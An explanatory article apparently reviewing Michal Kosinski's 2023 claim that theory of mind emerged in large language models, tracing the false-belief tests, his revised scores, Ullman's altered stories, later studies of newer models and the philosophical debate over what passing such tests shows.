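# Michal Kosinski's claims of emergent theory of mind in large language models

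## What did Michal Kosinski claim about language models in 2023?

Michal Kosinski is a computational psychologist at Stanford University's Graduate School of Business who specialises in psychometrics, the measurement of psychological traits. He took his doctorate at Cambridge, where he worked on predicting these traits from digital footprints, the records of people's behaviour online. He first became known for studies of what Facebook Likes and photographs of faces can reveal about a person, and later began studying AI models.

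On 4 February 2023, Michal Kosinski posted *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, a preprint, meaning a paper that had not yet been peer reviewed. A large language model is a neural network that learns, from very large amounts of text, to predict the next word; developers often train it further to follow instructions. Kosinski (2023) reported that recent models could solve tests that psychologists use to find out whether a child understands that other people can be wrong. The best-performing models came from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Kosinski proposed that they had acquired something like a human social ability that nobody had set out to give them.

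### Theory of mind and the false-belief task

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other unobservable mental states to others, and to use those states to predict behaviour. Psychologists began studying it seriously after David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked, in the late 1970s, whether chimpanzees have it. Many regard it as central to communication, empathy and moral judgement. Even great apes are far worse at it than humans.

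Beliefs can't be observed directly, so researchers have to infer them from people's answers. But most everyday beliefs are true, which makes the answers ambiguous. If Anna thinks the milk is in the fridge, and it is, a child who says Anna will look in the fridge may simply be reporting where the milk is. A false-belief task removes this ambiguity with a story in which a character believes something the reader knows is untrue, followed by a question about what the character thinks or will do. A child who can only report the facts will answer incorrectly.

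Kosinski used two types of false-belief task. In an unexpected contents task, also called the Smarties task, a container's label does not match what is inside. In a common version, a researcher shows a child a sweet box that holds pencils, then asks what someone else would expect to find in it. In an unexpected transfer task, someone moves an object while a character is away. In the best-known version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. Children usually develop theory of mind at around four or five, according to Gilson (2023) in *Are A.I. Text Generators Thinking Like Humans*, an article from Kosinski's own business school.

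### A by-product of learning to predict words

Kosinski hypothesized that language models could learn to track beliefs as a by-product of training, which adjusts the network towards whatever improves its predictions of the next word. Human writing is full of characters who want things, suspect things and disagree with one another, and the next word often depends on what one of them believes. After "Sally went to look for her marble in the", for example, the right continuation is the place where Sally thinks the marble is. A system that tracks what Sally has seen will predict that word better than one that tracks only the marble.

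Kosinski's example is a sentence in which Virginie believes that Floriane thinks that Akasha is happy. To interpret it, a reader has to distinguish between Virginie's belief, Floriane's belief, and the facts, since Akasha may not be happy.

Kosinski cited precedents for abilities arising in this way, including image-processing networks that had learned to count and language models that had picked up translation and arithmetic from next-word prediction. He also noted that in humans, theory of mind correlates with language ability and develops late in people with minimal exposure to language. The precedents make the hypothesis plausible, but they cannot show that training produces belief-tracking. The human evidence applies less well to language models, because children learn to talk while living among other people, whereas a model of the kind Kosinski tested had only text. Psychologists also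 disagree about how much of children's theory of mind comes from language and how much from other experience or innate mechanisms, as Cottier (2023) explained in *Have AI Language Models Achieved Theory of Mind?* in Discover Magazine.

Kosinski later made a broader argument in an interview with Dolan (2025), *Stanford scientist discovers that AI has developed an uncanny human-like ability*. He said that behaviour stems from psychological processes, so an algorithm that predicts behaviour must also model those processes. He admitted that he had at first overlooked this in his work on recommender systems and similar tools. On this view, language models are "models of the human mind". That claim is much broader than a set of short stories could establish.

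Kosinski wrote that the ability had "spontaneously emerged" because he saw no indication that anyone had deliberately built it into the models, and no research showing that anyone knew how to. The ability still had a source in the stories about beliefs that people had written. He was not claiming that the models were conscious. In the preprint, he treated empathy, moral judgement and self-consciousness as further abilities that theory of mind might enable AI to develop. When he spoke to Gilson about a separate experiment, in which ChatGPT had played a person trapped in a machine, he said outright that he did not claim ChatGPT was conscious or had goals.

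Kosinski's wording was less consistent about theory of mind (ToM) itself. In the preprint's abstract, he wrote that a "ToM-like ability" "may have" emerged. A page later, he wrote that the results "suggest" that the models possess theory of mind. These claims differ because a system has a theory-of-mind-like ability if it gives the right answers, but whether it possesses theory of mind depends on how it arrives at them.

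### The popcorn bag

Because the classic false-belief stories are famous and might have appeared in a model's training data, Kosinski had research assistants who did not know his hypothesis write 20 new stories of each type. One story, about a character called Sam, became the standard illustration of the debate.

Sam finds a bag she has never seen before. It is full of popcorn and contains no chocolate, but its label says "chocolate". She cannot see inside the bag, and she reads the label. The story uses the words "popcorn" and "chocolate" equally often, so a simple word count favours neither.

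Kosinski gave this story and a sentence to complete to davinci-003, the GPT-3.5 model that OpenAI released in November 2022. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and he recorded the probabilities of the words for the two foods. He reset the model after every completion so that no answer could influence another.

| What the prompt tests | Sentence to complete | "popcorn" | "chocolate" |
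|---|---|---|---|
| Actual contents | "She can clearly see that it is full of" | 100% | 0% |
| Sam's belief, directly | "She believes that the bag is full of" | 0% | 99% |
| Sam's belief, indirectly | "She loves eating" | 14% | 82% |

Kosinski included the indirect prompt, which begins by saying that Sam is delighted with her find, because the word "believes" could itself give the answer away. Writers often mention a belief when they are about to say that it is mistaken. Without that hint, the model still favoured chocolate, though less strongly. After answering the direct prompt, the model added that Sam was mistaken and should have looked inside. Kosinski argued that such responses would count as evidence of theory of mind in a human.

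Because a single story proves little, Kosinski checked whether something simpler could explain the answers. He shuffled the story's words into 10,000 random orders and put the same three prompts after each. The model produced a correct pattern of answers about 3% of the time, compared with the 12.5% expected from picking between the two foods at random, so word frequencies alone did not produce the original result. The model could still have relied on a cue that depends on word order, for example by naming whatever the character had just read on the label. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, a later version of the paper, Kosinski (2023) acknowledged this possibility and added control stories to address it.

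He also fed the model the story one sentence at a time and tracked how it completed the indirect belief prompt. Once the text had mentioned the label and Sam's unfamiliarity with the bag, the model gave popcorn and chocolate a probability of about 50% each. When the text stated that she could not see inside, chocolate rose to about 80%. He then added a passage in which Sam opens the bag, and chocolate fell to almost zero. This last change could reflect an update to Sam's belief, but it could also reflect reliance on the most recent food in the text, because the added passage ends with the word "popcorn".

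The unexpected transfer story gives better evidence. John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school, and Mark moves it to a box while he is away. davinci-003 gave a 100% probability that the cat was in the box and a 98% probability that John would look for it in the basket. In an extended version, Mark first moves the cat while John is watching. The probability that John would look in the basket dropped from 80% to 10%. It rose again when John put the cat back, and stayed high when Mark moved the cat while John was away. A rule such as "people look where they last put things" would have failed on the move that John saw. The model's predictions changed with what John had seen, at least in this one story.

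### The scores, and how they changed

Kosinski scored a series of models on all 40 tasks. Each task had an original scenario and a reversed one, which swapped the two contents or locations to rule out a preference for one word. Each scenario had three prompts, and a model earned credit for a task only if it answered all six correctly. A model guessing between two words would do that about once in 64 attempts.

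The results exist in more than one version, and people often quote them without saying which. Kosinski revised the preprint on 14 March 2023, keeping the title, and added GPT-4, which OpenAI released that month. The February figures below come from the original preprint, and the March figures come from a Stanford working paper by Kosinski.

| Model | Release date | February 2023 text | March 2023 text |
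|---|---|---|---|
| davinci-001 (GPT-3) | May 2020 | about 30%; below five-year-olds | about 40%; like 3.5-year-olds |
| davinci-002 (GPT-3) | January 2022 | 70%; like seven-year-olds | 70%; like six-year-olds |
| davinci-003 (GPT-3.5) | November 2022 | 93%; like nine-year-olds | 90%; like seven-year-olds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | not yet available | 95%; no age in the summary |

GPT-1 (2018) and GPT-2 (2019) solved almost none of the tasks in either version. The 93% for davinci-003 comes from solving all 20 transfer tasks and 17 of the 20 contents tasks. The exact figure is 92.5%, which is why it also appears as 92% in the same preprint.

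The ages are more doubtful than the percentages. davinci-002 scored 70% in both February and March, but its equivalent age fell from seven to six. davinci-003's score fell by three percentage points and its equivalent age by two years. The ages fell because Kosinski had changed his source of data on children. In February he used a 2012 study by Peterson, Wellman and Slaughter, and in March a 2001 meta-analysis by Wellman, Cross and Watson. Only 43% of five-year-olds passed in the 2012 data, a low figure for a test that children are supposed to master at about that age. The "nine-year-old" in the headlines was therefore partly a result of the comparison group Kosinski used.

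The test conditions also differed. Children usually have puppets or pictures to help them and often need only answer yes or no, while the models had to complete sentences about several variants of a story. Kosinski argued that this made his version harder in some ways. He may be right, but it also means that the children's and the models' scores do not come from the same test.

According to the February abstract, models from before 2022 had virtually no ability to solve the tasks. The March revision also moved that cut-off to 2020, so the ability now seemed to have developed over two and a half years, which was still fast, rather than abruptly in 2022. Kosinski told Gilson that he shelved the project after early GPT models did poorly on his first 20 stories, and that when he tried again in January 2023, the newest model "suddenly" got them right.

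These figures come from earlier versions of the paper, which Kosinski posted in seven versions between February 2023 and November 2024. The last version used a much stricter test, and GPT-4 solved 75% of its tasks while davinci-003 solved only 20%.

### First reactions

The popular press quickly picked up the age comparison. Hale (2023), in *ChatGPT Passes Theory Of Mind Test With Skill Of A 9-Year-Old Kid*, covered the preprint for the website IFLScience on 16 February. The next day, Discover Magazine's *AI Chatbot Spontaneously Develops A Theory of Mind* (2023) reported Kosinski's caveat that the models might be exploiting unknown patterns in language, but did not include an outside researcher's assessment of the claim.

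Specialists were more sceptical. By early April, Gilson had reported that the AI researchers Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis suspected memorisation, since GPT's training data would have included articles about theory-of-mind tests. Alison Gopnik, who studies children's cognitive development at Berkeley, had told the *New York Times* that the claim needed more careful and rigorous testing. But Microsoft researchers who ran similar tests on GPT-4 credited it with a very advanced level of theory of mind.

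Kosinski responded to the charge of memorisation by saying that the stories were new. That is a good reason to doubt that the model had stored these stories and their solutions, but a weaker reason to doubt that it had learned the general pattern, in which a story with a misleading label nearly always ends with somebody being misled.

Melanie Mitchell, a complexity researcher and critic of inflated claims about AI, accepted the models' results but rejected the claim that they showed theory of mind. In HOLO's *Do Large Language Models Display Emergent Theory of Mind?*, she said the results fitted earlier findings that language models can keep track of variables and attributes in simple stories, and that calling this theory of mind was "vast over-interpretation". On her reading, the popcorn story requires a model to track the bag's contents, its label and which of the two Sam has access to,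 then complete the sentence about Sam accordingly. Kosinski could respond that correctly tracking what Sam has access to is a large part of what psychologists are testing for. Popcorn stories alone cannot settle the matter, because a model that only tracks these details would give the same answers as one with theory of mind.

By May, researchers were trying harder stories that might separate the two. Cottier reported that the Harvard cognitive scientist Tomer Ullman, who agreed that the finding would be a watershed if true, had made the models fail with small changes to Kosinski's tasks. Maarten Sap, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, had asked language models more than 1,300 questions about characters' mental states, and even GPT-4 answered only 60% correctly. Sap told Discover Magazine that the models were easily tricked into using everything in the context, even when it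 was irrelevant. Kosinski's stories were short and contained almost no irrelevant details, so they had given the models little chance to make that mistake.

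## Did the result survive changes to the test questions?

Most of the result did not survive for davinci-003, the model behind the first headlines. By the end of February 2023, Ullman had responded to Kosinski's preprint with *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). He wrote four altered versions of each of two stories from the preprint, the popcorn bag and the cat in the basket. In all eight versions the character knows the truth, can see it, or at least has no reason to believe something false, so a system that tracks what people have seen and heard should change its answer. Ullman followed Kosinski's procedure and recorded the probabilities of davinci-003's completions.

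| Story | What Ullman changed | The model's wrong answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popcorn bag | The bag is transparent | Sam believes it is full of chocolate | 95% |
| Popcorn bag | Sam cannot read | Sam believes it is full of chocolate | 98% |
| Popcorn bag | A friend, whom Sam believes, has told her it holds popcorn | Sam believes it is full of chocolate | 97% |
| Popcorn bag | Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Sam believes it is full of chocolate | 87% |
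| Cat | Both containers are transparent | John thinks the cat is where he left it | 94% |
| Cat | The cat sits on the containers, not in them, and John looks around the room | John thinks the cat is where he left it | 97% |
| Cat | Mark phones John to say he is going to move the cat, and John believes him | John thinks the cat is where he left it | 97% |
| Cat | The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Mark thinks the cat is where he took it from | 99% |

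The question about Mark is probably the most damaging, because answering it requires no knowledge of plastic or reading. Mark put the cat in the box himself, yet the model still answered that he thought it was in the basket. Ullman suspected that davinci-003's training data included so many Sally-Anne stories that the model had learned to answer that characters will look wherever the object is not. The other failures are harder to diagnose. Ullman acknowledged that a model could get the "in" and "on" question wrong because it misunderstood the scene, without having any particular difficulty with beliefs.

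Ullman first reported that davinci-003 also gave the wrong answer to Kosinski's indirect prompt, "She loves eating", when the bag was transparent. He later traced this to a stray double space in the text he had given the model. The model favoured chocolate with the double space, but with a single space it favoured popcorn, the right answer, by 58% to 36%. The correction removed one failure out of many, but it is awkward for both sides of the argument, because a typing error that no reader would notice had changed the model's prediction about Sam.

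Kosinski's model had solved over 90% of his tasks, but Ullman used an analogy to argue that eight failures still mattered. Suppose someone claims a machine has learned to multiply, and it correctly answers a hundred questions such as 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 but fails completely on 213 × 261. Nobody would average these results and report over 99% success at multiplication. The one failure suggests that the machine has memorised answers, because a real method of multiplying would also work on larger numbers. The analogy is persuasive as long as the altered question needs only the ability under test. That is true of 213 × 261 and nearly true of the question about Mark, but a story about a transparent bag also requires knowing that transparency lets people see inside.

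### A test with true-belief controls

Kosinski rebuilt the test over the following year and a half, and his claims became more cautious. In August 2023 he changed "May" in the title to "Might". *Theory of Mind Might Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (Kosinski, 2023) added true-belief controls, which are versions of each story changed just enough that the character should believe the truth. On this test, davinci-003 scored 35% and GPT-4 scored 90%. The paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in autumn 2024 under a neutral title, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*. In the abstract, Kosinski wrote only of "ToM-like ability".

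The final test has 40 tasks, half about unexpected contents and half about unexpected transfers. Each task has eight scenarios: one false-belief story, three true-belief controls, and reversed versions of all four. Each scenario has two prompts, one about the facts and one about the character's belief. A model must therefore complete 16 sentences correctly to earn credit for a task, up from six in the first preprint.

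The popcorn story has three controls. In one, the label is correct. In another, Sam opens the bag and looks inside, and in the third, somebody tells her what it contains. A model could get the original story right by repeating the label or by assuming that characters in such stories are always mistaken, but neither method works on all four versions.

| Version of the story | What Sam should believe | "Repeat the label" | "Assume she is mistaken" | "Name the real contents" |
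|---|---|---|---|---|
| The label is false | chocolate | right | right | wrong |
| The label is correct | popcorn | right | wrong | right |
| Sam looks inside | popcorn | wrong | wrong | right |
| Someone tells Sam | popcorn | wrong | wrong | right |

Luck is also an unlikely explanation. If each prompt has two plausible answers, a model guessing at random would complete all 16 correctly about once in 65,536 attempts (2¹⁶). A more realistic assumption is that the model gets the facts of the story right and guesses only on the eight belief prompts. It would then pass 1 task in 256, or an average of 0.16 tasks out of 40, while davinci-003 solved eight.

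A model could still answer correctly by following a more elaborate rule, such as repeating the label unless the text mentions looking or telling. In a letter to PNAS, *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) therefore asked for further controls to rule out associative learning, in which a system links certain cues to certain answers. Researchers on animal minds already try to rule this out.

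### What happened to the scores

Kosinski gave the new test to 11 models. The small and older ones, including GPT-1, GPT-2 and the smaller versions of GPT-3, solved no tasks. The model davinci-002 solved 5%, davinci-003 and ChatGPT-3.5-turbo each solved 20%, and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75%.

davinci-003 lost its earlier score in two steps. It fell from 90% to 60% when Kosinski corrected the false-belief stories on the advice of reviewers, and from 60% to 20% when he added the controls. In numbers of tasks, it went from 36 to 24 to 8. So in 16 of the 24 tasks where it still handled the false-belief story and its reversal, it went wrong on at least one version in which the character had no false belief. Ullman had inferred this weakness from two stories, and Kosinski's own data showed it across the whole set. The headline comparison with nine-year-olds did not survive.

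GPT-4's score fell much less, from 95% to 75%. It solved 18 of the 20 contents tasks and 12 of the 20 transfer tasks. The 95% and 75% scores come from different releases of GPT-4, March and June 2023, so the change in the test may not account for the whole drop. GPT-4's answers on the cat story were nearly perfect. It gave a 99.4% probability that John would look in the basket when Mark had moved the cat in secret, and 100% that John would look in the box when he had watched the move or heard about it afterwards.

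Kosinski also found that models' scores on the two types of task had a correlation of 0.98, and he suggested that a single ability, such as detecting false beliefs, might explain both. The correlation is weak evidence for this because the models ranged from a small 2018 network to GPT-4, and the later models would score higher than the earlier ones on almost any two language tests.

Kosinski again compared models with children and put GPT-4 level with six-year-olds. The children's figures come from the same meta-analysis as in March 2023 and describe average performance on ordinary false-belief tasks. Those studies did not usually require a child to answer 16 questions about eight versions of a story correctly before earning any credit, and Kosinski acknowledged that his scoring was stricter than usual. If a child answered each belief question correctly three times in four, with errors scattered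 at random, the chance of getting all eight belief prompts right would be 0.75⁸, or about 10%. Real errors cluster, so the gap between the child's scores under the two rules would be smaller, but 75% is still harder to reach under Kosinski's rule. The comparison could well be unfair to GPT-4, especially since Kosinski cited research on four- to six-year-olds who make mistakes about true beliefs, and such children would lose marks on his controls.

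### Was the transparent bag a fair question?

In the revised paper, Kosinski replied that Ullman had picked two of the 40 tasks and written eight scenarios that the model failed. Such examples prove that failures exist but don't show how common they are. This is correct, and it applies equally to hand-picked successes. But by then Kosinski himself had measured a high failure rate for davinci-003.

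His other objection was that a model can fail for an irrelevant reason. Poor children once lost marks on an intelligence test because they did not know what a regatta was, and davinci-003 might similarly fail on a transparent bag because it does not understand transparency. That could explain the failures on transparent containers, but not the answers about the friend's testimony or about Mark. Kosinski's own test cannot check this explanation. Its controls include trusted testimony and a look inside the container, but none uses a transparent container, and in the revised cat story John and Mark close the basket and the box behind them. His version of the phone call is also easier than Ullman's, because Mark calls after the event and tells John that the cat is now in the box, whereas Ullman's Mark calls beforehand to say what he is going to do.

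In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) applied Ullman's alterations across Kosinski's 40 stories, which answers the complaint about selected examples. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its owner's unintended hints.) On the transfer stories, the March 2023 release of GPT-4 got 97.5% of the original belief questions right, 83.3% when someone had told the character about the move, and 68.8% when the question was about the person who had moved the object. It scored 0% both when the containers were transparent and when objects were placed on things instead of in them.

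The older davinci-002 did better on these last two alterations, scoring 66.7% and 71.4%. Shapira and colleagues offered two possible reasons. The first is that people rarely write stories in which somebody correctly believes the obvious, so a model that has learned more about stories may be more likely to predict a mistaken belief. The second is that developers train newer models to be helpful, which may lead those models to treat every detail in a prompt as relevant, including a label the character doesn't need.

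Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen then tested Kosinski's explanation in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (2024). They took 14 stories about transparent containers, added one piece of information at a time, and sampled each model's answer 20 times per story. If the model did not understand the word "transparent", a plainer description should help.

| What the story adds | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|
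| Nothing; the container is "transparent" | 20% |
| "See-through" in place of "transparent" | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 20% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 40% |
| She looks at the container and recognises what is inside | 90% |
| She looks at the container and recognises what the label says | 27% |
| She looks at the container and visualises what is inside | 56% |

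Explaining transparency made no difference, so the simplest form of Kosinski's excuse fails. Saying that the woman recognised the contents made a very large difference, and the last two rows suggest that this was not just because the story was longer or mentioned her mind. GPT-3.5 reached only 54% when it was also told that she recognised them.

Researchers disagree about what GPT-4 was missing. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, a review chapter, attribute the result to a gap in knowledge of the physical world. They argue that a model that has learned only from text has never seen a transparent bag, but can represent beliefs well enough once someone supplies the missing knowledge. Pi and colleagues thought GPT-4 was doing more than matching surface patterns, but argued that the step from seeing something to recognising it is itself a crucial part of theory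 of mind. Their reading seems better, because a sentence saying that a character recognises the popcorn comes close to stating her belief, which the model is supposed to work out for itself.

Ullman's test also lacked a comparison with people. He had called his alterations trivial, assuming that anyone with a theory of mind would handle them. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave similarly altered stories to people, who did worse than on the standard stories, where both people and models had been close to perfect. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) accepted the point in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, although it went against Ullman's earlier assumption. Readers of an altered story must combine beliefs with physical facts and ignore a misleading detail, and any of these extra demands may cause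 a failure. The models still did significantly worse than the people, so the extra difficulty explains only part of their failure.

### Altered stories and newer models

Ullman had predicted that later models might pass his variations, and he refused to publish a generator for more of them because developers could train models on its output. Hu and colleagues called this problem "training away". A company can train a model on each published failure until the failures disappear, much as someone could memorise the answer to 213 × 261 without learning to multiply. A good score on the popcorn bag story today is therefore poor evidence of theory of mind, and researchers need new stories to test for it.

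de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote some. In one, a see-through shoe box holds toys but has "nike shoes" on its label. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude, DeepSeek's R1 and Grok-3-mini, all of which can generate a chain of reasoning before they answer, and reported scores for seven of Ullman's eight kinds of alteration. The models solved most of the contents stories. Claude, GPT-5 and R1 earned full marks on the see-through box, the alteration that had defeated GPT-4, and all four models earned full marks on a transfer story in which the character hears about the move by phone. There were odd lapses. GPT-5 scored zero when asked which way a driver who cannot read would turn at a road sign.

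Reasoning seems to help. In one test, a man put toys in a box and falsely labelled it as containing shoes. With its reasoning switched off, Claude answered that he believed the box contained shoes. When asked why, it changed its answer and explained it correctly. De Haan and colleagues concluded that reasoning helps a model more reliably find answers it was already capable of finding, but doubted that it adds a new form of social understanding.

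Every model still failed two alterations. In one, a character called Adu puts a flower in a transparent bag of water, and someone moves it to an aquarium while he is out. In the other, the flower is moved from the top of a chest to the top of a suitcase. The models predicted that Adu would look where he had left it, and all scored zero except GPT-5, which got half marks on the transparent version. The researchers suggested that these stories require a mental picture of the room. A simpler explanation is that the stories say Adu "enters the room" but don't indicate that he has looked around, as Ullman's version of the chest story did. A person who has just walked in might well go to the chest first. Kosinski's complaint about swans also applies to these zeros, because there was only one story per alteration.

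GPT-5 also did well in a larger experiment. A study in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) varied the names, objects, colours and available information in a false-belief story. In every condition, GPT-5 gave a probability of about 100% to the container that matched the character's belief, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were inconsistent. In some runs, GPT-4o chose whichever container was now in the correct one's previous position. But the correct container was the same throughout, so a model that always predicted a mistaken belief could have passed.

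That is a real possibility for some reasoning models. de Haan and colleagues also reproduced results on a set of reworded Sally and Anne stories, with separate scores for false and true beliefs.

| Model | False-belief questions correct | True-belief questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77% | 59.5% |
| o1-preview | 100% | 36% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% |

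OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini, both older than GPT-5, were almost flawless when the character's belief was false but poor when it was true, the same fault that Kosinski's controls had exposed in davinci-003. More reasoning effort did not reliably fix this. It raised o1's true-belief score from 37% to 49% but lowered o3-mini's from 65.5% to 28.5%. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, still describes frontier models as brittle when researchers make simple changes to the format of these tests. The best results on fresh stories are now much stronger than any of davinci-003's, but no published test of GPT-5 has yet combined Kosinski's 16-prompt rule with the full range of Ullman's alterations.

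## Does passing these tests show that a model has a theory of mind?

Passing these tests does not by itself show that a model has a theory of mind. In the first preprint, Kosinski pointed out that psychologists treat success on false-belief tasks as evidence that a child has theory of mind. He argued that either the tasks are valid and a language model that passes them has theory of mind too, or they do not measure theory of mind and psychologists should re-examine the tests they give to people. Ullman noted that Kosinski took the first option.

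The dilemma did not apply to davinci-003, which failed once Ullman altered the stories. But Ullman expected later models to pass, so he also argued that nobody would face the dilemma even then, because people judge minds partly by what produces the behaviour. We can ignore a recorded "have a nice day" triggered by a detector, but it would be rude to ignore a person who said the same words. Similarly, a psychologist can trust false-belief tasks with children and still doubt that a model giving the same answers has a theory of mind, because children have been exposed to far less language and are probably built differently.

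The same story may test different things in children and in language models. A child who knows that the marble is in the box has to set that knowledge aside to say where Sally will look. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* suggests that a model with no body or viewpoint of its own may not face this conflict, which accounts for much of the task's difficulty for people.

Hu and colleagues added the example of the mirror test for self-recognition, in which a researcher puts a red dot on a child's forehead and watches whether the child, on seeing a mirror, touches the forehead or the reflection. An engineer could build a robot with one rule, to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass, but we wouldn't have to conclude that it recognises itself or that the test is useless for children.

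These examples show that Kosinski's dilemma is false, but not that language models are like the robot, whose single rule anyone can read. Ullman argued that researchers should start from a strong presumption against theory of mind in machines, because people readily see minds where there are none, though he believes a machine could have theory of mind in principle. His presumption is sensible, but he did not say how much evidence would overturn it.

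### Matching the answers or matching the process

Hu and colleagues argued that much of the disagreement comes from researchers using "has theory of mind" in different senses. It can mean that a model gives the same answers as people, or that it reaches them by the same computation. A stricter sense also requires that the computation use an internal theory of how beliefs and desires cause actions to infer mental states from actions. Kosinski's scores are direct evidence only about the answers. Hu and colleagues want researchers to study the computation.

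Psychologists disagree about how people infer others' mental states. Some think people use a theory of how minds work. Others think people simulate what they would decide in someone else's place, or link visible cues directly to mental states. There is therefore no settled standard for testing whether a model works as people do.

Requiring a model to match people exactly may also be too strict. Street, Siy and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, argued that superficial differences from human thinking should not disqualify a model whose own process is general and robust. This standard seems better because it excludes the mirror robot, which would also touch its forehead if it saw a red dot on a wall, but doesn't require a machine to copy a brain.

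### The Chinese Room and the brain replica

In the discussion section of his paper, Kosinski addressed a more basic objection, that no computer can understand anything. The philosopher John Searle argued for this view with his Chinese Room thought experiment. An English speaker sits in a room with instructions for responding to messages in Chinese. The replies are so good that people outside believe the person understands Chinese, but the person is only following instructions. Searle concluded that a computer running a program does not understand either.

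Some critics reply that the person and the instructions together understand Chinese. Kosinski instead accepted that there is no understanding in the room, but argued that the room is a misleading picture of a neural network. He compared the person following instructions to a single neuron, which receives signals, processes them and passes on the result. A Chinese speaker understands Chinese even though no single neuron in the speaker's brain does.

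He then imagined replacing every neuron in that brain with a tiny Chinese Room, whose operator reproduces exactly what the neuron did. Kosinski held that this replica would have the understanding, consciousness and theory of mind of the original, although none of the operators would know any Chinese. To connect the replica with language models, he built it up in stages:

1. Start with one room that does the work of one neuron.
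2. Add a few million more and arrange them in layers, as in a language model.
3. Train the network to predict the next word in Chinese texts. The operators begin with random instructions and refine them using feedback, until the network writes fluently and solves false-belief tasks.
4. Add further machinery, such as pumps for neurotransmitters, and keep enlarging and rearranging the network until it is a perfect replica of the brain.

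A single room has no theory of mind and the replica does, so theory of mind must appear somewhere in between. Kosinski thought it unreasonable to say that the replica would lose its abilities as soon as someone began removing neurons, since ageing brains keep many abilities despite heavy neuron loss. He left readers to decide whether theory of mind appears before, alongside or after the ability to solve the tasks, and whether current models have reached that point.

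The argument is a good reply to the claim that a model cannot have theory of mind because its parts blindly follow rules. It depends on the premise that a perfect functional copy of a brain has a mind, which Searle would reject. Even with that premise, it shows very little about language models, because the fourth stage allows unlimited rebuilding. A pocket calculator could also become a brain replica with enough rebuilding, and we would learn nothing about the calculator from that. Placing a language model on the path to such a replica requires knowing which features of the brain matter and whether the model has them.

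Kosinski also treated consciousness, understanding and theory of mind together, though a system may have one without the others. It might be able to track beliefs without being conscious, for example, so researchers can make progress on theory of mind without first settling the argument with Searle.

### Does the difference matter in practice?

Following Alan Turing, Kosinski argued that it makes little practical difference whether a model has theory of mind or only behaves as if it does. Turing observed that people follow a "polite convention that everyone thinks" rather than demanding proof that others do. A machine that tracks what people believe will be better at advising and deceiving them, whatever is going on inside it. People may also come to see such machines as more human-like, which could affect the machines' legal status.

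The process behind a model's answers matters because it determines how the model will behave in situations that nobody has tested, even though only the model's behaviour affects the user in any one conversation. Two models could answer all of Kosinski's stories correctly and then give different answers when the bag in the story is transparent. That difference would matter to a company relying on one of them.

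Kosinski used the cautious phrase "ToM-like ability" in the PNAS abstract. Less than three months after it was published, he made a much stronger claim, telling Dolan that language models are models of the human mind.

In the same interview, Kosinski answered sceptics who say that models rely on mere pattern recognition. He said that human intelligence could equally be called "just" pattern recognition, since the brain also extrapolates from the patterns in its own "training data". That is a fair reply to the word "mere", but it leaves open which pattern a model has learned. A model might have learned that characters in stories with misleading labels are mistaken, or that people believe what they have seen. Only the second pattern gives the right answer when the bag is transparent. Kosinski also wondered whether AI would ever become conscious, and said that consciousness was unlikely to be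 the ultimate achievement of neural networks, but his experiments provide no evidence on either point.

### The call for different tests

In a July 2025 letter to PNAS, Pang and colleagues wrote that newer models had improved so suddenly that their developers had probably trained or engineered them to solve theory-of-mind tasks. A model trained this way should attribute false beliefs to characters whenever a story has the familiar structure, so they proposed testing models with stories that say the container is transparent. They took the idea from an experiment that used goggles to test whether chimpanzees can infer what a competitor sees.

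GPT-4 had already failed that check when Pi and colleagues tested it. The failure fits the suspicion of deliberate training but does not confirm it, because a model could also over-learn the pattern from Sally-Anne stories in ordinary text.

More importantly, Pang and colleagues asked for tasks with radically different patterns, and for a cumulative case built on several kinds of evidence, as in research on animals. Models learn from text written by people who have theory of mind, and developers refine them using feedback from such people. A model might therefore reproduce the results of human reasoning by matching patterns, and changing only the names and objects in a task would not reveal this. Pang and colleagues did not rule out that models have genuine theory of mind.

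Kosinski appears not to have published a reply, but he had already answered part of the objection in his paper, where he wrote that exposure to similar stories is central to his hypothesis. Children also seem to develop theory of mind through stories and situations in which people's mental states differ. So learning from examples does not count against a model, as long as what it learned also works beyond those examples.

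### Tests beyond simple false-belief stories

Researchers had already begun to widen the range of tests. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* covers five kinds of test, given in 2023 to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B, and compares the models with a total of 1,907 people. On the tests other than the standard false-belief stories, GPT-4 scored above people on irony, hints and stories involving things like misdirection, but well below them on recognising a faux pas, where someone says something hurtful without realising it.

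In one of these stories, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa comes in, calls them horrible and hopes that Jill will get new ones. The test question is whether Lisa knew that the curtains were new, and the right answer is no. GPT-4 recognised that Jill would be hurt but usually said that the story did not give enough information to tell what Lisa knew. When the researchers asked instead whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or didn't know, GPT-4 answered every question correctly. It could make the inference, and its low score came from caution about committing to an answer.

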